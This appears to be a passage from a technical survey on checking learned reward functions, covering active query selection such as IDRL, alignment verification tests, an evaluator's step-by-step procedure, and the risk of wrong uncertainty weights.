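2. Pick the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain.
3. Ask the question whose answer should reveal most about that difference.

If the uncertainties about different states are independent, the variance of the difference in return is

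Σ (η₁(s) − η₂(s))² · σ²(s),

where η₁ and η₂ are the two policies' visitations and σ²(s) is the variance of the reward in state s. An exact answer about a state removes that state's term. The cherry's term is zero however uncertain its value is, because both routes collect it. Regan and Boutilier's rule uses the larger of the two visitations instead of the difference, so it could waste a question on the cherry.

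Lindner and colleagues tested IDRL on simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. They used the true reward to automatically answer 20 questions about short clips of movement. The table gives the regret of the policy trained on the reward learned from these answers.

| Choice of questions | Regret, swimming robot | Regret, four-legged robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 11.8 | 15 |
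| Most informative about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Most likely to improve on the best clip so far | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| IDRL, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidates updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

IDRL first queried the area near the start of the corridor and moved on as the policy improved, while the other methods spread their queries along the whole corridor. IDRL's learned reward was not necessarily more accurate overall.

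IDRL needed fewer questions but much more computation. It took about 40 hours when it updated the candidates 20 times, compared with two or three hours for the other methods. Its benefit varied between tasks. In a driving task, it was only slightly better than asking the questions that were most informative about the reward. In a set of standard robot tasks with 1,400 comparisons, it learned faster on average but did worse than random questions in a few of them.

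Lindner and colleagues also warn that IDRL may be a poor choice if the reward has to work in other environments, because it is designed to find a good policy in only one. They suggest choosing questions for a range of environments. Villin and colleagues later did something close to this.

Bajgar and colleagues tested whether visitation matters when the expert gives demonstrations instead of ratings. They compared questions chosen to reveal the reward with questions chosen to reveal the policy's regret. On grids of 100 squares with only two possible starting points, neither kind did better. But when they weighted the regret in each state by how often the policy visits it, true regret fell to zero by the 50th question, well ahead of the other methods. On smaller grids where the agent could start anywhere, questions about the reward did about as well as questions about regret. Weighting by visitation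 helps most when the agent uses only a small part of the environment.

They also prove an upper limit on the number of demonstrations that the unweighted version needs, but it is far too high to be useful for planning. With 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.9 and a fairly reliable expert (β = 4 in their formula), the limit is about 1.5 trillion demonstrations to get a policy within 0.1 of the best with 90% probability.

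In preference data for language models, the question is usually which of two responses people prefer. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, choose pairs according to

remaining uncertainty = margin of error − |estimated difference in reward|.

If the estimated difference in reward between two responses is 4 ± 3, the first is almost certainly better, so there is no need to ask for a label. If the estimate is 0.2 ± 0.5, either could be better, so a label is worth asking for even though the margin of error is much smaller. In an example with 100 unrelated comparisons, including one near tie with a difference of 0.1, a standard rule needs on the order of 10,000 labels and the paper's rule needs about 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

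But this rule weights errors only by whether they could reverse a ranking and ignores how much worse the resulting choice would be. Most of its questions are about near ties, where a wrong choice loses little. Zhao and Jun want every pair ranked correctly. They object to measures that consider only the best response, because a reward model should also distinguish the second-best from the third. They leave open how the reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained with it.

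The same approach can help a developer choose between finished models. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025) picks prompts that get different answers from the models that could still be best, since prompts on which those models agree are unlikely to show which is better. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) extends the idea to different kinds of feedback, such as demonstrations from different environments or kinds of expert, and picks the feedback that would be most informative for the reward's intended use.

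### Testing a reward without recovering it

An evaluator who only needs to know whether a learned reward leads to an acceptable policy can ask fewer questions than one who wants to recover the reward. In the four-outcome example, where A to D are truly worth 10, 8, 2 and 0, it is enough to check that the learned reward ranks A above each of the other outcomes, so the evaluator can skip the three comparisons among B, C and D.

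Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, generalise this to problems with many steps. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the type of ground in each square. For each state s, they take every best action a and every worse action b, and require

w · [Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)] > 0.

Here w contains the learned reward's weights, and Φ(s, a) is the discounted amount of each feature that the agent would encounter by taking action a in state s and then following a policy that is optimal under the true reward. If the learned reward meets every condition, optimizing it leads only to policies that are also optimal under the true reward. The inequalities are strict, so a reward of zero everywhere fails. Many of the conditions follow from others, and removing the redundant ones shortens the test.

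In one of their grids, an agent has to reach a goal on an island without entering the water. Two questions are enough, and the exact penalty for water doesn't matter. One question checks that the agent would rather reach the goal than keep walking, and the other checks that it would rather walk on land than enter the water.

The number of questions needed depends on what the evaluator can ask. If the reward has k features, the evaluator needs to ask for at most k reward values, or ask just one question if the agent can report its weights directly. If the evaluator can see only the agent's actions, no finite test can give certainty, because an agent that chose correctly once might choose differently the next time.

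A learned reward that passes the test guarantees zero regret, but one that fails can sometimes have zero regret too. Suppose two outcomes are both worth 10 and a third is worth 0, and the learned reward gives them 10, −5 and 0. The agent takes the first outcome and loses nothing, but the reward fails the test because it ranks the second outcome below the third.

The main difficulty is that the evaluator must already know which actions are best. For a driving task, Brown and colleagues inferred the true reward from answers about pairs of routes, then built a test from those answers. With simulated answers, the best tests classified every reward correctly, and one used only six of the original 100 questions. In a pilot study with real people's answers, accuracy was 72%.

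Brown and colleagues also prove that two questions can be enough to verify a reward for every environment with the same states. This is possible in principle but doesn't reduce the work in practice, because the evaluator must be able to build any test environment, and each answer is the agent's complete policy in one of them.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) criticises such tests for giving only a pass or a fail and for considering only optimal policies, although a developer may also care how the agent performs while it learns. The paper proposes TAC, the graded comparison of trajectory rankings described earlier. Brown and colleagues partly address the first criticism with a looser test that ignores comparisons where the estimated difference in value is below a chosen limit.

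No test of this kind can cover everything a large model might do. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a behavioural test provides no evidence about behaviour outside the situations it covers. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reports a proof by Agarwal that checking a neural network for a non-trivial alignment property over all its possible inputs is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. An evaluator can still test a limited list of deployments.

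### A procedure for an evaluator

These methods suggest the following procedure for checking a learned reward:

1. List the likely deployments and the candidate policies for each. Include the policy trained on the learned reward, the reference policy, and the best policies for other rewards that fit the data.
2. Remove differences that cannot matter in any of those deployments, such as scale and potential shaping, by canonicalisation.
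3. Optimise the learned reward at least as hard as the developer will in practice, and ask people to judge the result. This brings overvalued states to light, including those missing from the test data.
4. For each remaining uncertainty, multiply the plausible error by the difference in visitation between the trained policy and its best rival. Then estimate how much true value the agent would lose by choosing wrongly, and start with the largest loss.
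5. Correct the reward, train again and return to step 3. Stop when the policy no longer changes and the possible loss is acceptably small.

Step 4 needs both calculations because a large weighted error can cause a small loss, as it did on the road map. When training again would take too much compute, harm-aware accuracy can be used as a weak screen for language models.

To see why the evaluator has to repeat the process, suppose the four outcomes A, B, C and D are worth 10, 8, 2 and 0 but have learned rewards of 10, 8, 10.5 and 11. The agent takes D. Comparing D with A shows a loss of 10, so the evaluator corrects D's reward to 0. The error of 8.5 on C has no weight yet because neither policy takes C. After the correction, C has the highest learned reward, so stopping there would leave a regret of 8. A second round corrects C, and the agent then takes A.

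Optimising the learned reward finds overvalued outcomes but not undervalued ones. If the learned reward gives the better outcome, A, only 5, the agent takes B, and nothing in its behaviour reveals the mistake. The evaluator can discover the loss only if another source, such as an expert's demonstration, adds A to the candidates. Finding a better policy therefore proves that the error does harm, but the evaluator may not find one even when the error is harmful.

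### When the weights are wrong

The main weakness of all these methods is that the weights come from the same uncertain model the evaluator is trying to check. Suppose C, which the developer believes is worth −20 or 4, is really worth 30. According to the model, a question about C has no value, so nobody asks it. The agent takes A or B and loses at least 18. The answers about B fit the model, so they give no warning.

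In Brown and Niekum's experiments, the calculated limit was often below the true loss when the simulated expert acted at random 20% of the time but the model treated the demonstrations as nearly perfect. The limits were reliable when the model's assumption about the expert was more realistic. Bajgar and colleagues assume that the developer knows how reliable the expert is, but developers seldom know this about real people.

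Reward errors can also come from misinterpreting human feedback. A person might rate standing at a door highly because the goal is behind it. If the model treats that rating as a reward for standing there, the agent may never go through the door. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that, in a simple example, even slightly confusing the value of a means with the value of an end can produce a severely misaligned policy. More ratings of this kind would only increase the model's confidence in the wrong reward.

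Poor estimates of uncertainty can also make the questions ineffective. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several ways of estimating the probabilities of different rewards. In small grids, questions based on one existing method stopped helping after the first ten, apparently because its uncertainty estimates changed too little in response to the answers. With better estimates, questions based on value at risk clearly outperformed random ones in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task.

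An evaluator can reduce the risk by asking some questions about outcomes that appear irrelevant under the model. In the example, one question about C would reveal the mistake. Random checks are much less effective in a large problem. If the overlooked error affects one outcome in 1,000, a hundred random questions have only about a 10% chance of finding it.
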